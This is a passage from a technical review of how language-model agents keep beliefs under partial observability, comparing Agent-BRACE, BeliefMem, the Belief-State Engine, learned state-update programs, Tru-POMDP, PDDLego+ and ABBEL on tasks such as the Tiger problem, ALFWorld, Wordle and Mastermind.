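Agent-BRACE also depends on work that its designers did in advance. Its prompt requires at least one claim about the agent's location, each known exit, each object relevant to the goal, the inventory and progress on each sub-goal. When the researchers replaced this with a generic prompt and left out the imitation of GPT-5.4 mini, average success with Qwen3-4B fell from 79.3% to 69.3%. That is still better than PABU and the untrained model, which the researchers find encouraging for tasks where nobody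 can say in advance what to track. But it is below the 74.0% of the full-history agent, which the original version of Agent-BRACE had beaten.

The judge is a second source of help, because it has access to the true state of the game, which would be unavailable in most real tasks. When the researchers removed the two rewards that rely on the judge, average success fell only to 75.3%, still higher than every rival method. The judge seems to have helped in the two search games, since success without those rewards fell from 88% to 72% on Quest and from 81% to 72% on Treasure. It seems to have hindered on Cooking, where success rose from 69% to 82% without them.

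### Are the labels accurate?

The researchers checked the labels with the Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities are from the truth. It is the average squared difference between each claim's stated probability and its truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For a claim at 75%, the squared difference is 0.0625 if the claim is true and 0.5625 if it is false. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

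To apply this to words, the researchers counted "confirmed" as a probability of 1, "probable" as 0.75, "possible" as 0.5, "doubtful" as 0.25 and "unknown" as 0. The judge decided which claims were true. On Quest, the average score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14, where lower is better. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that guessing would get, although the researchers describe them as well below it.

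The conversion of labels to numbers accounts for part of the error. "Unknown" means that the agent has no evidence, but the scoring treats it as certainty that the claim is false. In an early sample, 68% of the claims labelled "unknown" were true, and each of those added the maximum error of 1 to the total.

The improvement shows that the agent learned more about the game, but not that it became better at judging its own uncertainty. Over the same steps, the share of claims marked "confirmed" grew from 21% to 52%, as the agent saw more of its surroundings. Those claims were right at least 95% of the time, so they add about 0.05 each. If every other kind of claim had stayed as inaccurate as it was at the start, the growing share of confirmed claims would still have lowered the average score to about 0.26.

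The results for individual labels are more favourable. Claims marked "almost certain" were true at least 91% of the time, and most of the labels that were off expressed too little confidence. The researchers consider this the safer kind of error, because a hesitant agent keeps investigating, while an overconfident one may do something it can't undo.

### How much a word can say

Labels for how certain a belief is come from intelligence work. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls a 1951 report in which American analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a senior reader at the State Department thought the phrase meant much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved it, their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

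Kent gave each expression a range of probabilities, such as 87–99% for "almost certain", 63–87% for "probable" and 40–60% for "chances about even". A first draft had eleven levels, but Kent cut them to five because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. Agent-BRACE has seven levels and uses some of the words differently. It ranks "unlikely" above "doubtful", which Kent lists as synonyms, and assigns 50% to "possible", a word Kent wanted to reserve for events whose odds the analyst could not estimate.

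In the standard Tiger problem, Kent's ranges happen to give different words to beliefs that call for different actions. One sound on the left makes it "probable" that the tiger is there (0.85), two make it "almost certain" (0.97), and the agent should open the right-hand door only after the second. If listening is right 88% of the time instead of 85%, the belief is 0.88 after one sound and 0.98 after two, and both count as "almost certain". With one decision left, opening the right-hand door is worth −3.2 after one sound and +8.0 after two, while listening is worth −1. The agent should therefore listen again after one sound and open the door after two, but its notes describe both beliefs with the same words.

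Any fixed set of labels can hide a difference that matters to the agent's decision. If the agent should change its action at a level of certainty that falls inside a label's range, the label doesn't show whether the belief is above or below that level. Numbers would avoid this problem, but Agent-BRACE's prompt forbids percentages, and the paper compares seven labels with two, not with numbers.

Words for probability also work only if the reader understands them as the writer did. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave each of 19 models a probability from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or phrase to describe it. In a separate request, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. GPT-5.5's number differed from the original by 4.5 points on average. Llama 3 8B's differed by 27.7 points, which is worse than the 25 it would have scored by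 answering 50 every time.

Agent-BRACE's models are smaller still, though training them together may teach them to use words for certainty in the same way. A human supervisor would not have had that training. Petridis and colleagues found that "possible" means about 51% to models on average and about 37% to people. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported from a survey of intelligence language that readers mostly agreed on "probable" and its near equivalents but disagreed a good deal about other expressions.

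### Several conclusions, each with a number

BeliefMem, which Liao and colleagues built, stores several candidate conclusions about each item the agent tracks, such as the status of API X, and gives each conclusion a probability. When the agent looks something up, BeliefMem returns all the main candidates, not just the most probable one.

A language model reads each new observation, extracts the conclusions it supports, and rates the strength of the evidence, Δ, from 0 to 1. A new candidate starts with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. When further evidence supports an existing candidate, its probability p rises to

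p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

This is called a noisy-OR rule. It treats each piece of evidence as a separate chance to establish the conclusion, so the remaining doubt is the old doubt, 1 − p, multiplied by the doubt the new evidence leaves, 1 − Δ. The limit of 0.99 prevents complete certainty. If an observation supports a rival conclusion, the candidate's probability drops to 0.25, whatever it was before.

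The Tiger problem shows how this differs from Bayes' rule. Suppose that the model rates every sound at Δ = 0.85.

| Sounds so far | Correct belief in "left" | BeliefMem's value for "left" | BeliefMem's value for "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.85 | – |
| left, left | 0.97 | 0.98 | – |
| left, right | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| left, left, right | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The rule is nearly right while the sounds agree, but once they conflict, the latest sound overrides all the earlier ones, and in the last row BeliefMem gives the wrong side the higher value. The two values also don't add up to 1.

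Liao and colleagues call BeliefMem's values confidence scores and say that they are not calibrated. They let each candidate conclusion keep its own score because the list of candidates is open-ended, and a well-supported conclusion's score shouldn't fall just because the list gets longer. They also offer evidence that the scores are good enough to rank candidates. As evidence accumulated in a set of 211 questions, the true conclusion came to have the highest score 87.7% of the time. In another test, they planted 102 false conclusions and then supplied a random mixture of accurate and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of the false conclusions as a memory that stored single conclusions.

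The main tests used two benchmarks, LoCoMo and ALFWorld. LoCoMo consists of questions about long conversations, and its F1 score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. With GPT-4o-mini, BeliefMem scored 42.4. The next-best system, Mem0, scored 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it and 41.0 according to its own developers. ALFWorld is a text game of household tasks. BeliefMem completed 59.9% of them, compared with 54.0% for the best of six other memory systems and 22.4% for an agent with no memory.

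Removing parts of the system shows where these gains came from.

| What the agent sees | ALFWorld success | LoCoMo F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the likeliest conclusion | 28.7% | 22.6 |
| All candidates, without probabilities | 51.8% | 28.5 |
| All candidates, with probabilities | 59.9% | 42.4 |

On ALFWorld, keeping the alternatives accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement, even though the agent doesn't know which is more likely. On LoCoMo, most of the improvement comes from the probabilities. However, the ALFWorld result provides little evidence about tracking a hidden state, because Liao and colleagues filled the memory with lessons from recorded expert games before the test began. The memory therefore held general knowledge about such tasks rather than beliefs about the house the agent was in.

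Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, found a narrower benefit with a different system, which applies Bayes' rule. On three LoCoMo conversations, keeping the latest value of each fact was as accurate as updating probabilities, because people in ordinary conversation seldom make unreliable statements that contradict what they said earlier. Singh then built a test with many contradictory and outdated statements, and gave the system an estimate of how reliable each statement was. On this test, updating probabilities scored 100, keeping the latest value scored 67, and a language model reading the raw memory scored 90. Stating uncertainty seems to help most when the evidence conflicts and the agent has some idea which sources to trust.

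### One key, three drawers

Labels and scores attached to separate claims have another limitation, which more precise numbers would not fix. Suppose an agent knows that a key is in exactly one of three drawers. It writes three claims: the key is possibly in the first drawer, possibly in the second and possibly in the third. It opens the first two and finds them empty. The key must now be in the third, but the third claim still reads "possible" because the agent has not looked in that drawer.

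Replacing the word with a probability of 1/3 doesn't help. If the three claims are read as independent, there is a 30% chance, (2/3)³, that no drawer contains the key, and a 26% chance that more than one does. The same claims would correctly describe a different cabinet, in which each drawer had its own one-in-three chance of holding a key. There, the agent would learn nothing about the third drawer from finding the other two empty. The agent should respond differently to what it finds in the two cabinets, but its notes are the same for both. Kaelbling and colleagues similarly criticized planners that mark facts as true, false or unknown, because they cannot represent some kinds of correlated uncertainty.

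If a key is in one of a thousand drawers, it is unlikely to be in any particular one. An agent that skipped every drawer where the key was unlikely to be would never open any. This resembles the lottery paradox, in which each ticket will almost certainly lose although one must win. *What I Disbelieve* (2026), a paper on measuring belief, credits the paradox to Kyburg (1961) and cites it as a problem for the idea that believing something means giving it a probability above some threshold.

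A written belief can avoid the problem by including the sentence "The key is in exactly one of these drawers." A capable model may not need that sentence, since it's common sense that a key can't be in two places. The danger is greater when common sense doesn't connect the claims, as when exactly one of three recent edits has broken a program. Agent-BRACE's format allows such a sentence, but its judge assesses each claim separately, so the training doesn't directly reward consistency among claims.

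Another solution is to store one probability distribution for each question instead of one probability for each claim. The hand-built system in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* gives each object a probability of being in each container, and these probabilities add up to 1. When the agent finds a container empty, the program sets that container's probability to zero and rescales the rest. If a key is equally likely to be in any of three containers, its probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0, 1/2, 1/2) after the agent finds the first one empty, and to (0, 0, 1) after the second.

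A language model can keep a probability distribution in its notes if something requires the distribution to be valid. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, includes a comparison with an agent called BLF, whose belief lists outcome probabilities, evidence and unresolved questions. The version of BLF used there must give a valid distribution over every outcome in the question, and it revises its belief by writing short programs.

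Unlike a forecasting question, a laptop fault doesn't come with a list of possible answers. When a new value appears in an observation, Singh's system adds it to the list with a tiny probability and rescales the others. This answers part of Liao and colleagues' concern about open-ended lists. But a separate distribution for each object still can't record that the key and the map are in the same drawer when the drawer is unknown. To record every such connection, the system would need a probability for each combination of locations, so the belief would grow exponentially, as an exact belief state does.

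## The case for keeping the belief outside the language model

When a program stores one probability distribution for the key's location, the probabilities add up to 1 however many drawers the agent has opened. Nothing guarantees this when a language model rewrites its own notes. Some researchers therefore want ordinary software to update the belief, and the language model to choose actions or suggest the possibilities.

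Chattopadhayay and Halder derive this division of labour from the theory of belief states. A belief state contains all the information from the history that an agent needs to choose its actions, so the agent should act the same way after any two histories that lead to the same belief. An agent prompted with its full history might not, because the order, length and formatting of the prompt can also affect what the model does. They argue that longer prompts and more reasoning don't solve this problem, because both add text without updating probabilities.

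### The Belief-State Engine

One remedy is the Belief-State Engine, a Python module of fewer than 400 lines that sits between the environment and the model. After each action and observation, the engine updates the belief using Bayes' rule and writes it into a new prompt. For the Tiger problem, the prompt lists the rewards, the available actions and a belief such as 0.8500 for "tiger-left" and 0.1500 for "tiger-right". After the model picks an action, the software discards everything the model wrote, so information from the history reaches the next prompt only through the belief.

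Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the classical theory of optimal planning applies to an agent built this way, as long as the model never sees the raw history. The proof doesn't show that the model will choose well, since a model that opened the left-hand door whatever the belief was would also meet the conditions. In practice, the design makes faults easier to locate. If the engine has the right probabilities for the environment, its belief is correct, and any bad decision comes from the model. An operator can also read the exact belief behind every action.

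### Tiger with a language model

A September 2026 test of the engine used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the Tiger problem. Three agents played the same 40 episodes, and each heard one sound before its first decision. The first agent received only the latest sound. The second kept a written belief and was told to include its best estimate of the probabilities. The third received only the engine's numbers.

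| What the agent reads | Opened the right door | Average return | Average times it listened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest sound | 80% | −12.0 | 0 |
| Written belief and latest sound | 80% | −12.0 | 0 |
| The engine's probabilities | 95% | +3.1 | 1.45 |

The agents without the engine opened a door at once in every episode, while the agent with the engine usually listened again first. An agent that waited for a lead of two would listen about 1.7 more times on average and choose correctly 97% of the time, so GPT-4o came close to the best rule. In another run, the engine was set to ignore the sounds, which kept the belief at 0.5. The agent was still listening when time ran out in 23 of those 25 episodes, so GPT-4o evidently responds to a probability in its prompt.

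The experiment is much weaker as evidence against written beliefs, because the agents didn't have the same information. No prompt mentioned that listening is right 85% of the time. The engine had this figure built in, so the model that received its probabilities got the information indirectly. The other agents couldn't know whether one sound was conclusive or nearly worthless. If listening were perfectly reliable, opening a door after one sound would have been right.

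The records of the written beliefs are also suspect. To score them, the researchers extracted probabilities from the agent's text and recorded 50/50 whenever the software couldn't read it. The average scores are exactly what a belief of 50/50 in every episode would produce. But the agent found the right door 80% of the time, and an agent with no idea where the tiger was would have found it only about half the time. This agent must have used the sound it heard, so the recorded numbers don't show what it believed.

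It may also have done very little reasoning. Its instructions were to write a line stating the belief and then an action. Even though its prompt was longer, it used 249 tokens per episode, compared with 459 for the agent that saw only the latest sound.

The difference between 95% and 80% is only six episodes, and the confidence intervals for the average returns overlap. When Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the engine again on 25 of the same episodes, the agent chose correctly in 21 (84%), down from at least 23 the first time. They attribute such changes to GPT-4o, which can answer the same prompt differently from one call to the next.

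A second task gave no clear winner. The agent attacks a simulated network of six computers, each either vulnerable or secure, so there are 2⁶ = 64 hidden states. Scanning a computer carries a small penalty and gives an unreliable result. A successful break-in earns 20 points and a failed one loses 5. The agent with a written belief had the highest average return, 7.9, compared with −2.8 for the agent with the engine and −5.4 for the agent that saw only the latest scan, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to rank the three.

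This task is also easier than its 64 states might suggest. The computers' weaknesses were independent of one another and never changed, because the researchers had not yet programmed the connections they planned. Six separate probabilities therefore described the belief completely, so the task did not test whether the engine can track connected facts.

The researchers could test their central claim, that the same belief can lead to different actions, only on the network task, using 24 pairs of histories. The agent with the engine was somewhat more consistent than the agent with a written belief. The agent that saw only the latest scan was the most consistent of all, so consistency alone does not show that an agent makes good decisions.

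The researchers planned to compare the engine with six alternatives but had the budget to run only two. They left out two conventional planners, an agent that reasons step by step from the latest observation, and a full-history agent. The last omission matters most because their argument is mainly an objection to full-history agents. They also postponed a test in which software would describe the engine's belief in words, which would have helped show whether the numbers themselves mattered or only the correct arithmetic behind them.

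### Programs that update the state

The engine needs to know how the environment behaves. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, instead use trial and error to find a short Python program that takes the old state, the last action and the new observation, and returns a new state. The language model reads this state in place of the history. The state is still text, such as a list of places the agent has searched, but no language model rewrites it.

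Their definition of a sufficient state depends on results. Take an agent whose model and instructions stay fixed. Let J(full) be its success rate when it reads the full history, and J(state) its success rate when it reads only the state. The state is sufficient if

J(state) ≥ (1 − ε) · J(full)

where ε is the largest relative loss the researchers will accept. They set it at 10%, so if the full-history agent succeeds in 80% of tasks, the agent with the state must succeed in at least 72%. Among the programs that pass, they prefer those that give the model less to read.

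Sinha and Mahajan's conditions require a summary to predict rewards and its own next value as well as the history does. Checking whether the agent succeeds is easier, and it allows the agent to reach the goal by a different route. But the result applies only to the agent tested. A state that is sufficient for a strong model might leave out something a weaker model needs, and a poor state can pass if the agent given the full history uses it badly.

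The search begins with a program that adds each new observation to the state. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then proposes changes to a program or combines two programs, and the researchers run the agent with the result. If the new program fails the test, the language model compares the agent's attempts with those of the full-history agent, looks for information that the program lost, and tries up to three repairs. The search repeats this cycle five or ten times and keeps the best program.

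The tests used ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks, and ScienceWorld, a text game of science experiments. For household tasks in which the agent must find an object and put it somewhere, the search produced a program of 278 lines. One of its rules, in simplified form, is:

```python
if observation_lists_contents_of(place):
    searched.add(place)
    if target in contents and held is None:
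        target_location = place
        phase = "pickup"
        places_to_search = []

places_to_search = [p for p in places_to_search
                    if p not in searched]
```

When the agent looks into a drawer, the program adds the drawer to the list of searched places. If the target is there and the agent's hands are empty, the program records the location, changes the current phase to "pickup" and clears the list of places left to search. The program correctly handles the case of a key in one of three drawers, because after two empty drawers only the third is left to search. It doesn't rank the places by probability, so the model must decide where to look first.

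Chittepu and colleagues compared the programs with keeping the full history and with two methods in which a language model shortens the history during the task. Their plain summarizer summarizes everything except the latest turn once the history passes a certain length. ACON, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses the agent's successes and failures to improve the instructions for summarizing. Chittepu and colleagues wrote their own version of ACON for these games. The table gives success rates on new tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent.

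| Task | Full history | Program | Summarizer | ACON | Change in input with the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALFWorld** | | | | | |
| Pick and place | 100% | 96% | 94% | 100% | −71% |
| Look at an object in light | 95% | 100% | 95% | 83% | −17% |
| Clean and place | 74% | 72% | 67% | 67% | −53% |
| Heat and place | 74% | 85% | 63% | 25% | −69% |
| Cool and place | 76% | 74% | 59% | 83% | −70% |
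| Place two objects | 90% | 86% | 83% | 42% | −7% |
| **ScienceWorld** | | | | | |
| Lifespan | 100% | 92% | 92% | 83% | −48% |
| Forces | 42% | 75% | 33% | 50% | +5% |
| Classification | 50% | 44% | 50% | 38% | −57% |
| Genetics | 67% | 83% | 58% | 58% | −38% |

Agents with programs had a lower success rate than full-history agents in six of the ten rows, but mostly by a few points. Over three runs of all 254 test tasks, agents with programs succeeded in 81.9% and full-history agents in 80.2%. The confidence interval for the difference was −1.8 to +5.3 points, so the programs cut the input a good deal without a detectable loss in success. Agents that read only their most recent steps, about as much text as the programs provided, succeeded in 71.9%, so most of the programs evidently kept useful information that a short window loses.

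For two of the tasks, placing two objects and the forces experiments, the search found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps. Episodes in the forces experiments end after 40 steps, so both agents read the same events, and the program's apparent lead of 33 points there is due to chance. On the 12 test tasks, the full-history agent scored 42%, 92% and 58% in three runs. Small differences elsewhere in the table could equally be due to chance.

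ACON's low scores may also come from a smaller test than the other methods had. Scores of 25% on heating and 42% on placing two objects are impossible with the 27 and 29 test tasks that Chittepu and colleagues list, but both are possible with 12 tasks. The comparison with the plain summarizer is more reliable, and the program did better than the summarizer on all six household tasks. But unlike MEM1 and PABU, neither ACON nor the summarizer was trained to maintain a written belief, so the results don't show that programs are better than the strongest systems that use text.

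The program for cleaning tasks records which objects are already clean. In a further test, the researchers hid this record from the agent, and its success rate fell from 73% to 4%, even though the agent had never mentioned the record in its reasoning. The agent found the object and then kept cleaning it until it ran out of steps.

Keeping the belief in a program saves more tokens as tasks get longer. In a navigation game that can last 576 steps, the agent given its full history read about 4,000 tokens per decision on average, while the agent with a program read 218. The program calculated the agent's position from its turns and forward moves and stored where the target had last come into view. The two agents did not differ significantly in success.

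### Hypotheses from the model, planning from software

A kitchen robot told to "prepare the kitchen for a party" can't start from a fixed list of states, because the objects the person wants, the cupboards they are in and the places they should go are all unknown. *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to suggest the possibilities and leaves the rest to a conventional planner.

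The model first proposes sets of objects that might satisfy the request and gives each set a confidence score. It then suggests a destination for each object. For objects the robot can't see, it also proposes and scores possible current locations. The software combines these suggestions into complete hypotheses, such as "the person wants crisps on the table, and the crisps are in the pantry cabinet". Each hypothesis gets a weight proportional to the product of its scores, and the weights add up to 1.

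After each action, Tru-POMDP removes every hypothesis that contradicts what the robot sees. If the total weight of the remaining hypotheses is below 0.3, it asks the language model for more and divides the missing weight among them. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.8 to the crisps being in the cabinet and 0.2 to their being in a drawer. The robot opens the cabinet and finds no crisps. Bayes' rule, applied to only these two hypotheses, would now give the drawer a weight of 1. Tru-POMDP instead leaves the drawer at 0.2 and divides the other 0.8 among new hypotheses from the model. It treats the model's failure to predict what the robot saw as a sign that the list of hypotheses was too short.

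A planning algorithm called DESPOT then chooses the action by simulating what might happen under the hypotheses. The choice accounts for what the robot could learn from opening a cupboard as well as what it could do immediately.

Tang and colleagues tested Tru-POMDP on 300 tasks in five simulated kitchens, with up to 29 closed compartments each. All the methods used GPT-4.1. Two agents that let the model choose actions directly, ReAct and Reflexion, succeeded in fewer than 20% of tasks that involved three or more objects. With a fuller description of the task, they reached about 40%. Tru-POMDP succeeded more often than any of them and used the fewest tokens. LLM-MCTS, which calls the model repeatedly while it plans, exceeded the ten-minute limit on every task.

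Removing parts of Tru-POMDP showed that its results depend on both the hypotheses and the planner. The results were substantially worse when the system kept only the most likely hypothesis. They were worse still when the model produced all its hypotheses at once instead of in separate stages, which the researchers attribute to invented details. They were worst when the researchers removed the planner, gave the model the full set of weighted hypotheses, and asked it to choose the next action.

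That last result suggests that the Belief-State Engine may struggle with tasks that require longer planning, because it also gives a model an explicit belief and asks it to act. GPT-4o could act well on a belief in Tiger, where a good decision requires looking only one or two steps ahead. In the kitchens, GPT-4.1 had to plan long sequences of actions, and a belief in the prompt was not enough. Newer models plan better, so the gap may now be smaller.

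Tru-POMDP's belief updates were fairly easy because the simulated robot saw the contents of open compartments without error and its actions always worked. The software could therefore permanently remove any hypothesis that an observation contradicted. If the sensor were sometimes wrong, the software would have to lower the hypothesis's weight instead, and it would need observation probabilities to calculate by how much. Tru-POMDP also treats the locations of different objects as independent, so it can't record that two objects are probably together.

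### Beliefs in a planning language

Conventional planners often read the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A PDDL description has two files. The domain file defines the kinds of object, the possible facts about them, and what each action requires and changes. The problem file lists the particular objects, the facts that are true now and the goal. In a navigation game, the problem file might contain

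```
(at kitchen)
(door-closed kitchen patio south)
```

A planner that reads the two files can work out that the agent must open the door before it moves south.

A PDDL description is normally taken to be complete, which is a problem when the agent has seen only one room. In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, Gong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have a language model translate what the agent knows so far into PDDL files and pick a goal within reach, such as entering a new room. The planner finds a sequence of actions and the agent carries it out. The model then adds the new observations to the files and chooses the next goal. If the planner finds no plan, or an action fails in the game, the model reads the error message and tries up to five times to correct the files.

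The PDDLego+ system did better than a model that chose its actions directly in six of eight comparisons across four models and two games, often by a large margin. In CoinCollector, the agent searches up to 11 rooms for a coin. With the reasoning model o3-mini, PDDLego+ succeeded in 86% of these games and the direct approach in 52%. On ALFWorld the figures were 38% and 5%. Without error correction, the formal approach succeeded in only 49% of CoinCollector games and 3% of ALFWorld games, so translating observations into PDDL brought no benefit by itself.

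The direct approach's 5% on ALFWorld is low by current standards. In Chittepu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 74% to 100% of ALFWorld tasks, depending on their type, by just reading the full history. The two set-ups differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Gong and colleagues may have found much of their advantage because the models available in 2025 were weak.

PDDLego+ also keeps less of the belief outside the language model than its formal files suggest. The planner calculates the consequences of the facts, but the model still chooses which facts to write. In a sample of 27 errors from failed ALFWorld games, Gong and colleagues found that the model sometimes invented objects. In one case it recorded a wine bottle in a cabinet, though the agent had never seen one. It also overwrote old facts when it should have added new ones, which erased the record of rooms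 the agent had already visited. The planner can reject a badly formed sentence or an impossible goal, but it can't detect that the wine bottle doesn't exist, so the error appears only when the agent tries to act on it.

### What the software still needs

Defenders of plain text can reply that each of these systems depends on something many real tasks don't provide. The Belief-State Engine needs T and Z, the probabilities of how the environment changes and what the agent will observe. Suppose the engine is configured with a listening accuracy of 85% when the true accuracy is 65%. After two sounds on the left, it reports a belief of 0.97 instead of about 0.78, and the model opens a door when it should keep listening.

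The engine flags any observation to which it assigns zero probability, but two sounds on the left are possible at either level of reliability. The model can't catch the error either, because the engine is designed not to show it the sounds. A full-history agent might notice over a long game that the sounds contradict one another too often. Hiding them from the model is harmless only while the engine's probabilities are right.

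Chattopadhayay and Halder accept that none of their guarantees hold if the description of the environment is wrong. They suggest treating uncertain probabilities as part of the hidden state, or learning them from data. The first option makes the belief larger and usually impossible to compute exactly. With the second, the guarantees cover only the learned description, which may differ from the real environment. Where T and Z are known, a reasoning model may be able to write and run the Bayes update as code itself, so a separate engine would add less.

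The learned programs don't need probabilities, but an agent needs somewhere to practise while it learns them. The searches for the ten types of task took 5,948 practice episodes and 860 calls to a language model. A company can't easily let an agent fail hundreds of times with real customers. The programs also rely on predictable wording. The one for placing objects recognises a new location by searching for the phrase "you arrive at", which works because the game always uses it. Customers could describe the same laptop fault in many different ways. The household programs did, however, transfer well to a different model, Qwen-3.5-397B, whose success with them was within 1.5 points of its success with the full history, a difference that was not statistically significant.

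PDDLego+ needs a vocabulary that can express every relevant fact, and the model must invent most of it. It also needs specific error messages, such as "The door is closed", because a message like "nothing happened" doesn't help the model correct its files. Gong and colleagues name this dependence as a limitation.

The hardest problem for all the probabilistic designs is a possibility that nobody has listed. Under the Bayes update, a state that starts with zero probability stays at zero unless some action can lead to it. More evidence only moves probability among the states already on the list, so the belief can give a very high probability to the best of several wrong answers.

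The list is less likely to leave out the truth when a language model supplies it, because the model can draw on common sense. The model can still miss the truth, as GPT-4o did when it listed causes for Arumugam and Griffiths's customer-service task. Tru-POMDP also instructs the model to give each object the same destination in every hypothesis within a batch. If the model chooses the wrong shelf for the crisps, no hypothesis in the batch describes what the person wants. The robot then has to try the wrong shelf, learn that the task isn't finished, and ask for another batch.

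Asking for new hypotheses after the old ones fail works best when observations can rule out a hypothesis completely. A support agent rarely gets such clear evidence. Suppose its software tracks three possible causes for a laptop that starts only occasionally: a faulty charger, battery or charging port. The real cause is coffee on the circuit board. The symptom is compatible with all three tracked causes, so none is ruled out and nothing triggers a search for a fourth. Even if the customer mentions the coffee, the software has no state for a damaged circuit board and no probability for the remark, so a person or a language model must extend the list before the software can use the remark.

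## Do written summaries keep what the agent needs?

A language model isn't limited to a fixed list of faults, so it can write down a remark about coffee as soon as the customer makes it. But it will do so only if the remark seems important at the time. Suppose the customer says at the start that the laptop first failed during breakfast. The agent is thinking about the charger and writes down only that the fault comes and goes. Ten questions later, it has ruled out the charger, the battery and the charging port. It can now recover the clue about breakfast only if it has kept the full history, not just its notes.

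Two different histories can lead to the same summary, as with "probably on the left" in the Tiger problem. *KVMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents with very long histories, points out that the agent then can't recover the difference if a later decision depends on it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that the agent also has to write the summary before it knows what it will need.

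This proves only that a summary can lose something important. Merging histories does no harm when the same action is best for all of them. Experiments are needed to measure how much a language model loses in practice.

### Belief-only agents against full-history agents

*ABBEL* makes the most direct comparison. Its agent calls the language model twice per step, first to update the belief and then to choose an action. The update prompt includes a warning that the next action will depend on the new belief alone, so the belief must include everything necessary. The action prompt gives the number of attempts used so far, with instructions to gather information and not to gamble on an answer before the last attempt.

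In one game of Wordle, the secret word was GUARD. The agent's old belief excluded C, O, N and Y, and allowed R anywhere but second. The agent guessed STARE and learned that S, T and E were absent, A was third and R was fourth. Its new belief listed the seven excluded letters and the two fixed positions. The update dropped the old note about where R might be, but this lost nothing useful because R's position was now known.

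The researchers compared this agent with a full-history agent, which read every past action and observation but not its own earlier reasoning. They also tested a third agent that wrote beliefs in the same way but kept the full history. Comparing it with the other two separates any benefit of writing beliefs down from the effect of losing the history.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 each played 40 rounds of five games: Wordle, Mastermind, Twenty Questions, a city-guessing game and a customer-service task. The games allowed 6 to 20 steps. Acting on the belief alone lowered success by up to 17% for Gemini, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 50% for DeepSeek V3.

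These figures are each model's worst result in five games. With 40 rounds per condition, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 10 percentage points, so Gemini may have lost little or nothing. In most games, it did about as well with beliefs as with the full history. The DeepSeek models' losses are too large for chance alone to explain. The DeepSeek models had particular trouble with customer service, where the replies are free-form sentences and it is harder to tell what to keep.

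The agent with both a belief and the full history rarely did better than the agent with only the full history, and sometimes did much worse. So in these games, unlike in the bomb game, a written belief helped little as a reminder. When DeepSeek R1 had the history, it tended to ignore the belief and work everything out again. In one Wordle game, the belief correctly gave the word's form as S_ART, but R1 wrote several paragraphs questioning whether the last letter was T before proving it from the earlier guesses.

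### Omissions, bad inferences and false memories

The researchers read the agents' records and found that one problem was omission. In the customer-service task, the agent would ask a question and the customer would reply "I'm not sure". The agent had learned nothing about the fault, so it left its belief unchanged and asked the same question again. An exact belief about the fault alone would have the same weakness, because it would also leave out that the customer doesn't know the answer and won't know it on the next turn either. *PABU* keeps a list of attempted actions to avoid this kind of loop.

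Another problem was faulty inference. In Mastermind, the agent has to find a four-digit code, and after each guess it learns how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the code but in the wrong place. Some agents assumed that the code had no repeated digits, which is not a rule of the game. That assumption rules out 4,960 of the 10,000 possible codes. Once the assumption is in the belief, the agent treats it in later steps as something it has learned.

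Models also invented memories. In one game of Mastermind, the code was 4518. According to DeepSeek R1's written belief, the code began with 45 and ended with one digit from 1, 2 and 3 and one from 7 and 8, in either order, which left twelve possible codes. The feedback for its next guess, 4517, was that three digits were in the right place and the other was not in the code. Only three of the twelve codes fit that feedback: 4518, 4527 and 4537.

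While updating its belief, R1 cited a partial match from an earlier guess, 4578. The researchers say the agent never made this guess, though their comment gives it as 4568, apparently by mistake. From the nonexistent guess, R1 concluded that the code must end in 7. Its new belief listed 4527 and 4537 as the only possible codes and added 1 and 8 to the excluded digits, which ruled out the right answer.

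Suppose the agent then guesses 4527. It learns that 4 and 5 are in place and that the code contains neither 2 nor 7. Neither of its two codes fits, so it can tell something is wrong. But its notes don't record which guesses led it to exclude 1 and 8, so it can't tell which conclusions to give up. A full-history agent with the same false memory could look through its guesses, find no 4578, and work out that only 4518 fits them all.

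A belief-only agent can sometimes recover from such a mistake by testing its conclusions again, but this uses up guesses. An agent that goes wrong on its fifth guess may still have time in Mastermind, which allows twelve, but it has only one guess left in Wordle, which allows six.

### Shorter prompts and less reasoning

By step 20, the beliefs were between 21% and 52% as long as the history. In some games they became shorter as the agent ruled out possibilities. Gemini's beliefs grew longer in Twenty Questions, where it just added each answer to a numbered list.

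Two beliefs from that game show what a shorter text can lose. After 15 questions, Gemini had a list of 15 numbered claims, including that the item was formal, had a collar and had short sleeves. DeepSeek R1 had one short paragraph about a strapless bridal top. Both beliefs were easy to read, but neither described the answer, which was "waistcoat". The published examples don't show whether the simulated player gave misleading answers or the models misread them. But Gemini could pick out the claim about sleeves and ask about it again, whereas R1 had merged its answers into a single description and marked part of it "confirmed".

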